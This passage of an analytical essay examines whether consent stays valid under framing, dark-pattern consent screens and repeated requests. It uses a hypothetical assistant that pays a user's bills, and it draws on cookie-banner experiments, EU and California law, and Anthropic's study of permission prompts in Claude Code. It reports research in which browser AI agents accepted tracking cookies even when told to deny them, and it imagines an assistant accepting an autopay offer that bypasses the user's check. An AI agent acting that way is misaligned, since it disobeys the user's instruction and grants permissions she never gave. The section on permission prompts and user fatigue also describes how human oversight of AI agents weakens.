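Chwang takes a position between Hanna's and Director's by comparing framing effects with ignorance. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists are seriously injured, even if the figures would have put her off. Her purchase is also valid if the seller tells her that 90 per cent of riders are satisfied and she would have walked away on hearing that 10 per cent are not. Consent to surgery has stricter requirements because the stakes are higher and doctors know far more than patients can easily find out. Chwang argues that both reasons apply to framing as well. If ignorance of the risks would invalidate consent in some setting, a framing effect would too, and the doctor should try to remove it.

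So Director and Chwang agree about couches and bicycles but disagree about operations. Director points out that buying a house is also a high-stakes decision, and that estate agents probably frame loan rates without invalidating the sale. But Chwang's claim is conditional, so he can reply that if a buyer's ignorance of the loan's cost would invalidate her agreement, a framing effect would too.

The comparison with ignorance is imperfect, though, because an ignorant patient lacks a fact that would give her a reason to refuse, whereas a patient swayed by wording may know every relevant fact. Chwang replies that both choose less autonomously, because someone whose answer changes with the wording is not reasoning consistently. He adds that a drunk person's consent to sex can be invalid even if nobody has threatened or deceived her. This shows that other things can invalidate consent, but not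 that framing is one of them, because drunkenness impairs judgement generally and a framing effect need not.

They also disagree about whether doctors can remove the effect. Chwang cites one study in which telling participants to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects, and another in which the effects disappeared after participants listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. Director doubts that this generally works, quoting the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who finds little evidence that teaching people about their biases gets rid of them. The two claims are compatible, since listing advantages and disadvantages is different from being taught about bias. Chwang requires doctors to deal with only the most important framing effects, just as they don't have to teach patients all of chemistry.

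If a person reverses their answer when a request is reworded, that is evidence that they may have misunderstood something, though none of this shows that a reversal is enough to invalidate consent. When the stakes are high, a party who knows that wording matters has good reason to check whether the person understood.

### Mara's two messages

Suppose Mara's assistant could ask her to change the same setting with either "Turn off confirmations to save time" or "Let me spend without asking you". She agrees to the first wording but would have refused the second.

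The first message mentions a benefit and the second mentions what Mara is permitting, so they give her different facts, unlike "90 per cent survive" and "10 per cent die", which are equivalent. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes equivalence framing, which presents the same facts from different sides, from emphasis framing, which selects different true facts. The philosophers' dispute is about equivalence framing, so it applies only once Mara knows the same facts under either message.

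A "confirmation" can also be a receipt that arrives after a payment, so Mara might think she is only stopping the receipts. Her waiver would then fail even the minimal standard in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, because she would not know what she was consenting to. The second message leaves out the time she would save, and fewer people may accept it, but it is better in this respect because it makes clear that the assistant will spend her money without asking.

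If Mara understands that both messages mean the same thing in practice and would still answer them differently, the four views differ. On Hanna's view, Mara's "yes" cannot make it permissible for the assistant to pay without asking. Gelinas would not treat the fact that she would probably have answered the other message differently as a defect in itself. Director would generally consider her waiver valid, like the purchase of the couch. Chwang's answer would depend on the stakes. A waiver for bills up to 150 euros resembles buying a bicycle, but a waiver for bills of any size is closer to agreeing to surgery, especially if the provider knows how often its assistant pays forged invoices and Mara has no way to find out.

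### Why no wording is neutral

Even a description meant to be neutral can influence a patient's decision. Chwang considers a pie chart that shows 90 per cent survival and 10 per cent mortality without putting either into a sentence. Someone still has to choose the colours, and a patient who pays more attention to red may agree when red stands for survival and refuse when it stands for death. Giving both figures in words does not guarantee neutrality either. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who read both figures, much like those who read only the survival figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who read only the mortality figures.

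Chwang's more basic objection is that a description without an obvious slant has no special authority. Two patients might both refuse the operation when they hear the mortality figure and both accept it when they see the chart, even though only one of them really wants it. The chart can't show which one, because both patients respond to it in the same way. Similarly, "Change your confirmation settings" sounds neutral, but it omits the time Mara would save and the money she could lose, and it would suit a user who cared about neither.

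The Milan experiments show that some wordings lead to fewer mistakes than others, and a provider can choose an accurate description even if it cannot find a neutral one. It can also be rational for a reader to respond to wording. If a surgeon chooses to talk about survival, the patient may reasonably take this as a sign that the surgeon recommends the operation. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* therefore rejects the assumption that rational people must always treat logically equivalent statements alike.

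Director argues that if doctors cannot avoid framing, the fact that framing may be manipulative gives them no reason to prefer one description to another, so they should use the one that helps the patient get what she wants. He considers an objection adapted from Robert Noggle, in which a man on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into people but is not thereby excused for bumping a rival for a job out of the door. Director replies that the man should bump people harmlessly or to their benefit. His defence assumes a doctor who acts in good faith and tries to learn what the patient wants. On his account, a malicious doctor who framed a choice against the patient's interests would act wrongly, although the consent might still be valid, depending on the theory of autonomy. A provider that gains from fewer confirmations is not entitled to the assumption of good faith just because it had to word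 the request somehow.

### A new frame for every user

An assistant that writes a new message for each user can look for the wording that user is most likely to accept, while a provider that sends everyone the same message will put some people off. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 30 would accept either of Mara's two messages, 25 would accept only the message about saving time, 25 would accept only the message about spending without asking, and 20 would refuse both. If everyone gets the same message, 55 people switch off the check, compared with 80 if the assistant can predict which message suits each person.

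Thirty people would still agree under either wording, but their share of those who agree falls from more than half with a single message to less than two in five with tailored messages. Tailoring therefore makes a "yes" weaker evidence that the user wants the check off regardless of how the assistant describes it. Anyone who inspected only Mara's message would miss this, because an honest provider might have sent the same sentence to everyone.

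Gelinas's and Director's arguments still apply to each of these users, so the tailoring does not by itself invalidate their waivers. But it makes it harder for the provider to claim that it didn't know the wording would affect their answers. Chwang accepts that most doctors are not experts on framing, though he thinks someone on the medical team should be. If an assistant selects a message because it predicts that Mara would refuse the alternative, the provider can also use that prediction to identify her as someone whose answer it should check.

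## How the design of consent screens changes choices

The design of a consent screen can change people's answers even if its wording stays the same. A designer can brighten one button, move another to a different page, or decide what happens when the user closes the window. A design that pushes people towards a choice they might not otherwise make is called a dark pattern.

Much of the evidence about dark patterns comes from cookie banners, the pop-ups in which websites ask permission to store cookies, small files in a visitor's browser that advertisers can use to follow her from site to site. The stakes are much lower than Mara's. Someone who accepts cookies without thinking might still read a request for unlimited payments carefully, so the effects may differ in size on Mara's screen. But her screen has the same parts as a cookie banner, and experiments can show which of them matter.

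### Hidden buttons, colour and order

A simple cookie banner has buttons to accept all cookies or reject those the site doesn't need, a link to a settings page, and often an X that closes it. A designer who wants more acceptances can put the reject option only on the settings page, so that refusing takes several clicks and accepting takes one. The designer can also list the accept button first, give it a brighter colour, choose labels that favour it or tick boxes in advance. Every banner also has a default, which applies if the visitor makes no choice.

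Early experiments on cookie banners without a reject button were small, and their results conflicted. In 2020, Nouwens and colleagues tested banners on 40 American students. Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, report that removing the decline button from the first page in that test lowered the refusal rate from 45 to 23 per cent and raised acceptance by 23 percentage points. But Grassl and colleagues found no significant difference among 228 British users. The evidence on colour was also weak. In a German study by Utz and colleagues, about 79 per cent of users accepted when the accept button stood out, compared with 72 per cent when both buttons looked alike, but the researchers did not test whether chance could explain the gap. Two other studies found no significant effect of colour.

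Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran a much larger test in people's own browsers. In it, 563 American users of Google Chrome installed an extension that showed one of six banners, chosen at random for each website. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension passed their choices on to the websites wherever it could, so the choices had consequences.

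The baseline banner showed all three options in the same style. With this design, participants accepted all cookies on 65 per cent of the assigned sites and 61 per cent of the sites they visited on their own. The table gives the change, in percentage points, for other designs.

| Design | Choice affected | Assigned sites | Normal browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option only on the settings page | Rejecting all | −17.8 | −9.4 |
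| Reject option only on the settings page | Accepting all | +8.3 | +5.4 |
| Accept option only on the settings page | Accepting all | −46.4 | −42.7 |
| Accept button at the top | Accepting all | +2.0 (not significant) | +3.8 |
| Accept button at the top, other buttons grey | Accepting all | +3.5 | +3.1 |
| Reject button at the top | Rejecting all | +1.4 (not significant) | +2.0 |

Hiding an option had a far larger effect than changing its colour or position. On the assigned sites, participants rejected all cookies 24 per cent of the time with the baseline banner, and hiding the reject button cut that rate by about three quarters. In normal browsing, greying out the other buttons had no detectable effect beyond that of putting the accept button first. Opening the settings page added about four seconds to a decision that usually took around seven.

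Some people who could not see a reject button accepted everything, some closed the banner, and others went through the settings. The share who accepted only certain kinds of cookie rose from 3 per cent to 8 per cent on the assigned sites. Across the experiment, 83 per cent of these selective choices allowed cookies for preferences and site functions, but only 7 per cent allowed them for advertising. These users seem to have objected mainly to advertising cookies, an objection they could not express with a single accept button.

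Extra steps discourage people from accepting as well as from refusing. When participants had to open the settings page to accept, at most 19 per cent did so, and many closed the banner instead. That low acceptance rate is no better evidence of what people want than the inflated rate on an ordinary commercial banner.

Farronato and colleagues left out persuasive wording because testing it would have needed more participants, so their results do not show how much a label matters. They also tested highlighting only in favour of accepting. Bielova and colleagues tested it in favour of both accepting and declining, in an online experiment with 3,947 people in France. Each participant saw one of six designs, including a control banner with identical accept and decline buttons. Unlike earlier researchers, they found that highlighting the decline button had a substantial effect. Two new designs,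 based on research into how people make decisions, had the strongest effects.

Habit might reconcile these results. Bielova and colleagues mention the hypothesis that years of dark patterns have taught people to click "accept" automatically. If so, a brighter accept button would have little effect because people already click it out of habit, but a brighter decline button might interrupt them. Neither experiment establishes this explanation.

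### Effects on later choices

Bielova and colleagues also found that a banner's design could affect what people chose shortly afterwards, even when the later banners were neutral. A person might therefore accept on a neutral banner partly because of an unfair one she saw earlier. Farronato and colleagues found no such carry-over in their pilot tests. This may be because they showed each participant a mixture of designs, which gave participants little chance to form a single habit.

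If the French result holds for other kinds of consent, a provider that wanted to rely on Mara's answer would need to consider the screens she saw earlier as well as the one where she switches off her check. Suppose her assistant has shown her a bright "Continue" button on harmless notices all week. Even if its final request has two identical buttons, she might still press the one in the familiar place.

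### Closing the banner

The default matters because many people close the banner without choosing. Participants closed the baseline banner on 22 per cent of sites in normal browsing, compared with 8 per cent of the sites they were assigned to visit. American websites usually treat closing as acceptance, but 52.2 per cent of participants thought it rejected cookies. Only 21.7 per cent thought it accepted them, and the rest were unsure.

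Someone who closes a banner because she thinks this refuses permission has not consented. Even the minimal standard that Millum and Bromwich defend requires her to know that she is giving consent. If Mara's assistant displayed a notice about automatic payments and treated her click on the X as permission, she would not have waived her protection, even if she was pleased with the result.

Data protection authorities in Europe disagree about what it means when a user closes a consent screen. According to Farronato and colleagues, Italy and Sweden treat it as indecision, while France and Luxembourg treat it as refusal. In either case, the website doesn't have the user's permission.

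How often banners appeared during normal browsing had no significant effect on choices. Half the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, and the other half at most once an hour. However, participants became more likely to close banners as the days passed. One week of cookie requests is limited evidence of how people would respond to an assistant that repeats the same request for months.

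### Which arrangement leaves users best off

Farronato and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much people gain or lose under different rules. They divided participants into three groups: "acceptors" (45 per cent), who get most value from accepting cookies; "rejectors" (18 per cent), who strongly dislike sharing data; and "discerners" (37 per cent), who are more willing to adjust the settings. They put a dollar value on each arrangement, using participants' incomes to price the time spent on banners. The table shows their estimates of consumer surplus, roughly the benefit people get minus the cost of choosing. Only the differences between rows are meaningful.

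| Arrangement (dollars per user per week) | All users | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual American banner: reject option hidden, closing accepts | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| European norm: all options visible, closing rejects | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| All options visible, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| All options visible, closing accepts, and users know this | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
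| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

Among the banners that show all the options, those that treat closing the banner as acceptance leave people best off on average, because most participants were willing to share data and an "accept" default gives more of them the outcome they prefer. The rule that most protects consent is therefore not the one that leaves people best off.

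The overall advantage over the European norm is only seven cents a week, though, and rejectors lose about a dollar. In describing its model, *Designing Consent* also reverses its survey result, saying that 52 per cent expect closing to accept cookies and 22 per cent expect it to reject them. If the calculation used these reversed figures, correcting them might eliminate the advantage. The sample may also affect the result, because people who agree to install a research extension that records their browsing probably mind tracking less than most.

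Closing a banner would not be consent even if the advantage were large. If you take a neighbour's ladder while she is out, she has not lent it to you, even if she would gladly have done so. The estimate is relevant to which default a regulator should choose for people who don't answer, because a regulator might reasonably care about the average. But a company that claims a particular user's permission needs that user to have given it.

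These differences are small compared with the gain from asking only once. If people could make one choice in their browser that applied to every website, they would gain about 3.70 dollars a week more than with the best banner, nearly all of it from saved time. Participants spent 7.34 seconds on a baseline banner in normal browsing and visited about 53 sites a week. Site-by-site consent would be equally good only if a banner took just 0.64 seconds. In the closing survey, 62.4 per cent preferred a browser-level tool, and 13.4 per cent preferred to choose site by site.

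A browser-level cookie choice is a standing permission, much like Mara's decision to switch off her check for all later bills, but her possible losses are far more uneven. Accepting cookies on one more website rarely does much harm, whereas a single forged invoice for 9,000 euros would cost her more than she could save by skipping confirmations for years. The cookie result supports asking people less often when each decision matters little, which is consistent with letting her assistant pay small bills without asking.

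### How many acceptances a design produces

An experiment can show that a design raised the number of acceptances without showing whose answer it changed. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people accept on a neutral screen, and that 72 out of 100 similar people accept when the refuse button is hidden. The gap is about as large as the one Nouwens and colleagues found. If the hidden button turns nobody away, the 72 include 50 people who would have accepted anyway, and the design accounts for the other 22:

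(72 − 50) / 72 = 31 per cent

So the design accounts for 22 of the 72 acceptances, or nearly a third. But all 72 people pressed the same button, so no one can tell from the record which 22 accepted because of the design.

The calculation assumes that the design deters nobody who would otherwise have accepted. Some people may notice the missing button, become suspicious and leave. If five of the 50 who would have accepted do so, 27 of the 72 acceptances are due to the design, or 37.5 per cent. At the extreme, the design wins over all 50 people who would have refused and loses 28 who would have accepted, which raises the share to 69 per cent. The totals alone therefore show only that the share due to the design is between 31 and 69 per cent.

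The figures from Farronato and colleagues give a much smaller lower limit. Hiding the reject button raised acceptance on the assigned sites from about 65 to 73 per cent, so at least 11 per cent of the acceptances were due to the design. It also removed three quarters of the rejections. Both figures are correct, and a provider could quote the first to argue that its banner hardly matters, while a critic could reply with the second. The second is more informative about the people the reject button is there to protect.

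A user's consent can be valid even if the design caused her to accept. One user may not have found the refuse button and concluded that she had to agree. Her consent does not meet even Millum and Bromwich's minimal standard, because she did not know how to refuse. Another may have known where the button was and decided that protecting her privacy was not worth the four seconds it took to refuse. On Mandava and Millum's account, her consent is probably valid because refusing was a reasonable alternative, although the website's operator may have treated her badly. Some of the 50 who would have accepted anyway may also have misunderstood the request. Utz and colleagues found that, even with a neutral banner, 48 per cent of users thought declining cookies would block or break a website.

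The 31 per cent therefore measures the doubt about each acceptance, and other evidence can reduce that doubt. If Mara opened the settings page, considered a limit of 300 euros and then removed the limit altogether, the layout of the first screen probably did not determine her choice. If she pressed the only visible button two seconds after the screen appeared, her provider knows very little about what she wanted.

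### When an AI agent clicks the banner

Some people now have AI agents browse websites for them. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) tested what these agents do when a cookie banner blocks a site. They ran 24,120 trials on mock sites, with six language models, nine banner designs and tasks such as checking the weather or shopping. Some agents received no instruction about privacy, some were told to deny all cookies, and others were told to treat the task as an emergency.

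With no extra instruction, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5 per cent of the trials in which they made a choice on the banner. Agents told to reject all cookies still accepted them in 14.4 per cent. These results show that the design of the banner made a large difference.

| Banner | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, told to deny |
|---|---|---|
| No decline button | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Boxes ticked in advance | 98.7% | 37.3% |
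| Manipulative wording | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Accept button highlighted | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Neutral control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Decline button highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |

The first row partly reflects a lack of choice, because the banner had no decline button. More surprisingly, highlighting the decline button (last row) reduced acceptance by 30 percentage points, although nothing else in the request changed. Agents told to deny consent also failed to do so far more often when the banner had ticked boxes or no decline button than when it was neutral.

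The models differed widely as well. GPT-4o-mini failed to follow the instruction in 46.7 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 1.8 per cent. Newer models have superseded all six, so these rates don't describe the agents people use today. The trials still show that an agent can fail to follow an instruction in ordinary language, and that a banner designed to steer people can also influence software.

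When an AI agent accepts a tracking request, the user may never learn of the request. Saito and colleagues call this "invisible consent", but it is doubtful whether the user has consented at all. People can authorise others to agree to things for them, as when a company director lets an assistant sign for deliveries. But asking an agent to check the weather does not obviously authorise it to permit tracking, and telling it to deny all cookies rules out that authority. The tracking company still receives the same signal as it would from a person's click.

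Mara could lose her protection in this way without changing a setting herself. Her assistant might visit an electricity supplier's website to pay an 80-euro bill and see a screen offering to collect all future payments automatically. If the assistant accepts, Mara's check stays on, but the supplier's payments no longer go through it. The supplier could then take 400 euros the next month without Mara receiving a request.

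### What privacy law counts as consent

Legal rules on consent screens are most developed for personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes. Websites must get consent that meets this standard before they place tracking cookies. Closing a banner that half of users misread can hardly count as an unambiguous indication of their wishes. Saito and colleagues also doubt that an agent's click is specific and informed enough.

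The definition doesn't specify how a consent screen should look, so national authorities have filled in the details. The French authority, the CNIL, which commissioned Bielova and colleagues' experiment, says that refusing must be as simple as accepting. It has penalised companies whose banners took one click to accept and several to refuse. It recommends a banner with two identical buttons, but this is not binding, and it had no specific requirements for colours at the time of the experiment. The CNIL was sensible to deal with hidden buttons first, given what Farronato and colleagues found.

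The California Consumer Privacy Act, as voters amended it in 2020, provides that agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent. It defines a dark pattern by its substantial effect on a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Philosophers would call this a rule about validity, because the company still lacks permission after the user clicks "agree".

The attribution sum shows that such a rule is ambiguous. If 72 people agreed on a screen with a dark pattern, the rule might cancel all 72 agreements or only the 22 that the design produced. Nobody can identify those 22, so cancelling only their agreements would be impossible in practice. Cancelling all 72 overrides 50 people who would have agreed anyway, but it does them little harm if the company can ask again on a fair screen. For low-stakes permissions like these, cancelling every agreement seems better.

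### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Privacy law covers only personal data, but Mara's check protects her money. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader law on dark patterns. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

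Article 10 contains the general ban. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, traders could not run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that fall under the 2005 directive or the GDPR. The new ban would cover every trader with an online interface. (The EU's AI Act separately prohibits certain manipulative techniques.)

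An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that a draft leaked two days before publication had ten entries, and that the law would ban fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives another example from the published proposal, false claims that a product is almost sold out. These examples come from shopping and subscriptions, so the general ban may matter more than the list for a screen that asks a user to give up a safeguard.

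Unlike California's rule, Article 10 judges the trader's conduct, not the validity of each user's answer. If an experiment like the one by Farronato and colleagues showed that a design was likely to distort choices, an authority could therefore act without identifying the customers it affected. In certain cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But a fine does not by itself settle whether a particular customer's waiver released the company from its duty.

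The proposal also covers AI agents that conclude contracts for consumers. The law firm William Fry describes the relevant provision, Article 26, in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). When a consumer first uses such an agent, she must expressly choose one of three settings: confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria she sets (such as a maximum price), or confirm none. She can change the setting at any time. Under the proposal's recitals, a consumer does not waive her rights by using an agent, even a fully autonomous one.

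This is close to Mara's check, but the rule might not protect her. Article 26 concerns new contracts, and her assistant mostly pays bills under existing ones. The article also excludes financial services, and a bill-paying service may count as one. The rule would apply more clearly if the assistant ordered a 400-euro printer for her. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents.

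A screen that requires users to choose between three settings can still give one a bright button and hide another. Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's digital fairness rules. It would presumably apply to an agent that displayed "never ask me" in large letters and put the price limit behind two further screens. Regulators would still have to decide when a design undermines the choice. Evidence from cookie banners suggests that they should look for hidden options before considering button order.

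Whatever setting the consumer chose, the agent would still have to tell her if its provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, and ask her to confirm. The provider could not avoid this duty by redesigning the screen. William Fry points out that under this rule an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone within its instructions, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask whenever a conflict arose.

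## What repeated requests do to consent

An agent that asks its user to confirm every contract protects her only if she reads what she confirms. People who repeatedly face the same kind of request often become less attentive or less resistant, which is known as consent fatigue. The term covers two processes that affect consent differently: habituation, in which people stop reading what they approve, and attrition, in which they read and understand the request but eventually give in.

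Mara could experience both. Her assistant asks her to confirm each bill above 100 euros, and by the fortieth bill she may tap "confirm" without looking at the amount. The assistant can also suggest every evening that she switch off this confirmation step. She may fully understand the suggestion and accept it only to stop hearing it.

### Habituation and attrition

In *The crisis of consent* (2014), the Dutch legal scholars Bart Schermer, Bart Custers and Simone van der Hof argued that stricter consent rules could weaken consent. When the law requires more companies to ask for consent, and each of them to explain more, people face more requests and more text than they can deal with. They become desensitised and agree without thinking.

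In *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*, Choi, Park and Jung (2018) describe "privacy fatigue" as a mixture of exhaustion and cynicism, in which people tire of protecting their data and doubt that it does any good. In their survey, this fatigue had a stronger effect on people's behaviour than concern about privacy did.

Habituation threatens consent by removing understanding. If Mara taps "confirm" on a 9,000-euro invoice that she mistakes for the electricity bill, she does not know what she is consenting to, so her tap fails even Millum and Bromwich's minimal standard. Her provider might reply that she chose not to read a clear notice, but Dougherty holds people responsible for skipping terms only if the terms are of reasonable length, and it seems natural to require a reasonable number of notices too. Who chose the number also matters. If Mara set the limit at 100 euros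 herself, the provider is only keeping its promise when it asks her about forty bills. Its excuse is weaker if it splits one decision into five screens.

Repeated requests don't impair a user's understanding, so any defect in the consent must be in its voluntariness. Mandava and Millum would regard Mara's waiver as valid because she could have refused, but repetition changes what she gets by refusing. If she is asked only once, she can refuse with one tap and the matter is settled. If the request returns every evening, she must either give up the check or keep it and continue to be asked. She would probably prefer to keep the check and not be asked again, but the screen has no option for that.

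In Dougherty's example of the club owner, the validity of the consent depended on whether the customer was entitled to do what he threatened. The validity of Mara's waiver may likewise depend on whether her provider is entitled to keep asking. A friend is surely entitled to raise an idea twice, but a company that owes Mara a protection has a much weaker claim to ask her every night to give it up. It is hard to say after how many nights the company loses the right to ask.

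### The arithmetic of asking again

Repetition can produce a "yes" even if nobody gets tired. Suppose that on any given evening there is a 5 per cent chance that Mara agrees to switch off the check, perhaps because she is in a hurry or a good mood, and that each evening is independent of the others. The chance that she refuses *n* times in a row is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that she agrees at least once is:

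1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives a 40 per cent chance that she has agreed by the tenth request, 64 per cent by the twentieth and 79 per cent by the thirtieth. From the fourteenth request onwards, she is more likely than not to have agreed.

These figures matter because a "yes" usually lasts until the user reverses it, while a "no" lasts only until the next request. Mara's first "yes" therefore outweighs all her earlier refusals, and given enough evenings, almost everyone in her position loses the check. If each answer lasted one day, the check would be off about one day in 20, which fairly reflects how often she wants it off. Making a "yes" expire after 30 days would help, but if a "no" lasted one day, the check would still be off 61 per cent of the time.

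Asking again also makes a "yes" weaker evidence of what a user wants. Suppose that 20 out of 100 users want the check off and accept 90 per cent of the time, while the other 80 want to keep it and accept 5 per cent of the time. A single request produces about 22 acceptances, 18 of them from people who want the check off. After 20 requests, about 71 people have agreed to turn the check off, but only 20 of them want it off.

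The other 51 waivers may still be valid, because people change their minds and a later answer normally replaces an earlier one. Director's point about framing also applies here, since a passing mood can lead someone to consent validly. But a provider that words a request one way may not know that the user would have refused a different wording, whereas a provider that has asked Mara 20 times has 19 refusals on record and so has good reason to doubt that the twentieth answer is a settled decision.

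The assumption that every request has the same chance of success is unrealistic, and changing it can change the result substantially. If half of all users never agree and the other half agree 10 per cent of the time, the first request succeeds 5 per cent of the time, but only 44 per cent of users have agreed after 20 requests. If repeated requests wear users down, more of them agree. For example, if the chance of agreement starts at 5 per cent and rises by one percentage point after each refusal, 63 per cent of users have agreed after 10 requests. Annoyance might also make some people refuse more firmly. A provider could check its records to find out which pattern fits its own users.

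### Approving commands in a coding assistant

Some of the most direct evidence that people become habituated to an AI system's requests comes from software development. Claude Code, an assistant from the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running a command that its settings do not already allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people review these requests.

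A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

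The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with habituation, but about five in six testers who met the dangerous command early also approved it, before they had much chance to tire. Fatigue within the session therefore explains only a small part of the failure. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to a computer that wasn't theirs.

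Repetition may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers may have been more likely to reach the dangerous one late. Comparing testers who saw the same number of prompts at different speeds would help separate the effect of repetition from that of carelessness.

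The artificial setting could have affected the results in either direction. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, while people with no project or files of their own at stake may take less. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise a low figure. The article announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, and poor human review was part of the case for the change.

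Anthropic's records of real use raise similar concerns. Users approved 97 per cent of individual permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the assistant presented for approval. The high approval rate for prompts would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably were. The comparison is imperfect because a plan gives people more to disagree with, and users may reject one simply to ask for changes. But it suggests that users who approve almost every command still exercise some judgement.

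The experiment measured whether testers noticed a dangerous request among many harmless ones. It did not test whether people get tired of being asked and give in, because nobody who refused had to answer the same request again. The testers who approved the command may not have felt any pressure.

### Why cookie banners gave a different result

In the cookie experiment by Farronato and colleagues, how often banners appeared had no significant effect on people's choices. In an earlier draft of the study, *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) report that the group with more frequent banners saw 76 per cent more of them. If repetition wears people down, this group should have behaved differently.

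The results probably differ because the two experiments measured different things. Farronato and colleagues recorded which button people pressed, not whether they had read the banner. Someone who always accepts cookies will press the same button whether she reads carefully or not, because one cookie banner is much like another. Habituation shows only when a request ought to get a different answer, such as the planted command. Similarly, Mara's approvals would look normal for months if every bill were genuine, and her inattention would show only when a forged invoice arrived.

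The cookie experiment may also have started too late to detect the change. Its participants had seen cookie banners for years, so a busier week may have added little to an existing habit. The coding testers received far more requests in a single session. Each prompt also held up their work until they answered it, whereas people could close a cookie banner.

Time may matter more than the number of requests. In the cookie experiment, the rise in closed banners over the week occurred at both frequencies. Farronato and colleagues assigned the frequency at random, so they could separate the effect of extra banners from that of passing days. These effects can't be separated in Anthropic's figures, because a tester who has seen 50 prompts has also worked for longer. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent might come from ordinary tiredness or impatience to finish.

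An experiment could settle whether the number of requests or the time spent in a session makes users less careful. It would randomly vary the number of harmless prompts, keep the session length fixed, and then show a dangerous prompt. If time is the cause, a provider gains little by cutting the number of requests and should worry more about asking Mara to approve a large bill at the end of a long day.

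### Waivers that come from fatigue

People who tire of requests can often stop them with one click. In Claude Code, 62 per cent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or used a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Either choice is a standing waiver, like Mara's.

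Such a waiver may have a reason other than fatigue. A developer working on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it may sensibly decide that prompts are a waste of time. But when fatigue is the reason, the waiver tends to cover more than the requests that caused it. Frequent, harmless requests cause most of the irritation, while "don't ask again" can also remove the rare request that would have prevented a disaster. Mara might tire of requests about bills of 110 or 120 euros, but switching off her check also lets through the invoice for 9,000 euros.

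Some people may not realise how much they have given up. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Only 5 per cent allowed any command, but another 43 per cent had rules such as allowing anything that runs through Python. A Python program can do almost anything the user can, including deleting files, so in practice the second kind of rule is nearly equivalent to the first, even though it looks more limited.

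This affects whether consent is valid, because consent covers only what the person understood the request to mean. The patient who agreed to give a small blood sample did not agree to give two pints. A professional programmer probably knows what Python can do, and so has little ground for complaint. Mara has more if a button marked "don't ask again for this supplier" also covers any company that uses the supplier's name on an invoice. She might have validly waived the check for her electricity company but not for a fraudster using its name.

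Habituation also makes the waiver seem more reasonable. A person who would notice only one forged invoice in 20 loses little protection when she stops checking invoices, and she saves the time she spent checking them. If Mara reasons this way, she is not confused, and her waiver may well be valid. But her provider's repeated requests may have made the check useless. If the provider could have kept it effective by asking less often and at better moments, it deserves little credit for relieving her of the burden.

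A standing waiver also prolongs the effect of a moment's inattention. If Mara is tired when she approves a single bill, her inattention affects only that payment, but if she clicks "don't ask again", it affects every later payment, including those she would have examined carefully the next morning. The button usually appears on the prompt that annoys her, so she tends to see the offer when she is least inclined to think about it.

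### Waiting periods after a refusal

Lawmakers in the European Union have proposed limiting how soon a website may repeat a request for cookie consent. The limit is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that the European Commission published in November 2025. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that one of the Commission's aims was to "limit consent fatigue".

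The lawyers Schöttle and Calabro (2025) explain the Commission's version of the rules in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*. A website must let people refuse with a single click, and it may not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months after a refusal. If they accept, it may not ask again while it can lawfully rely on that consent.

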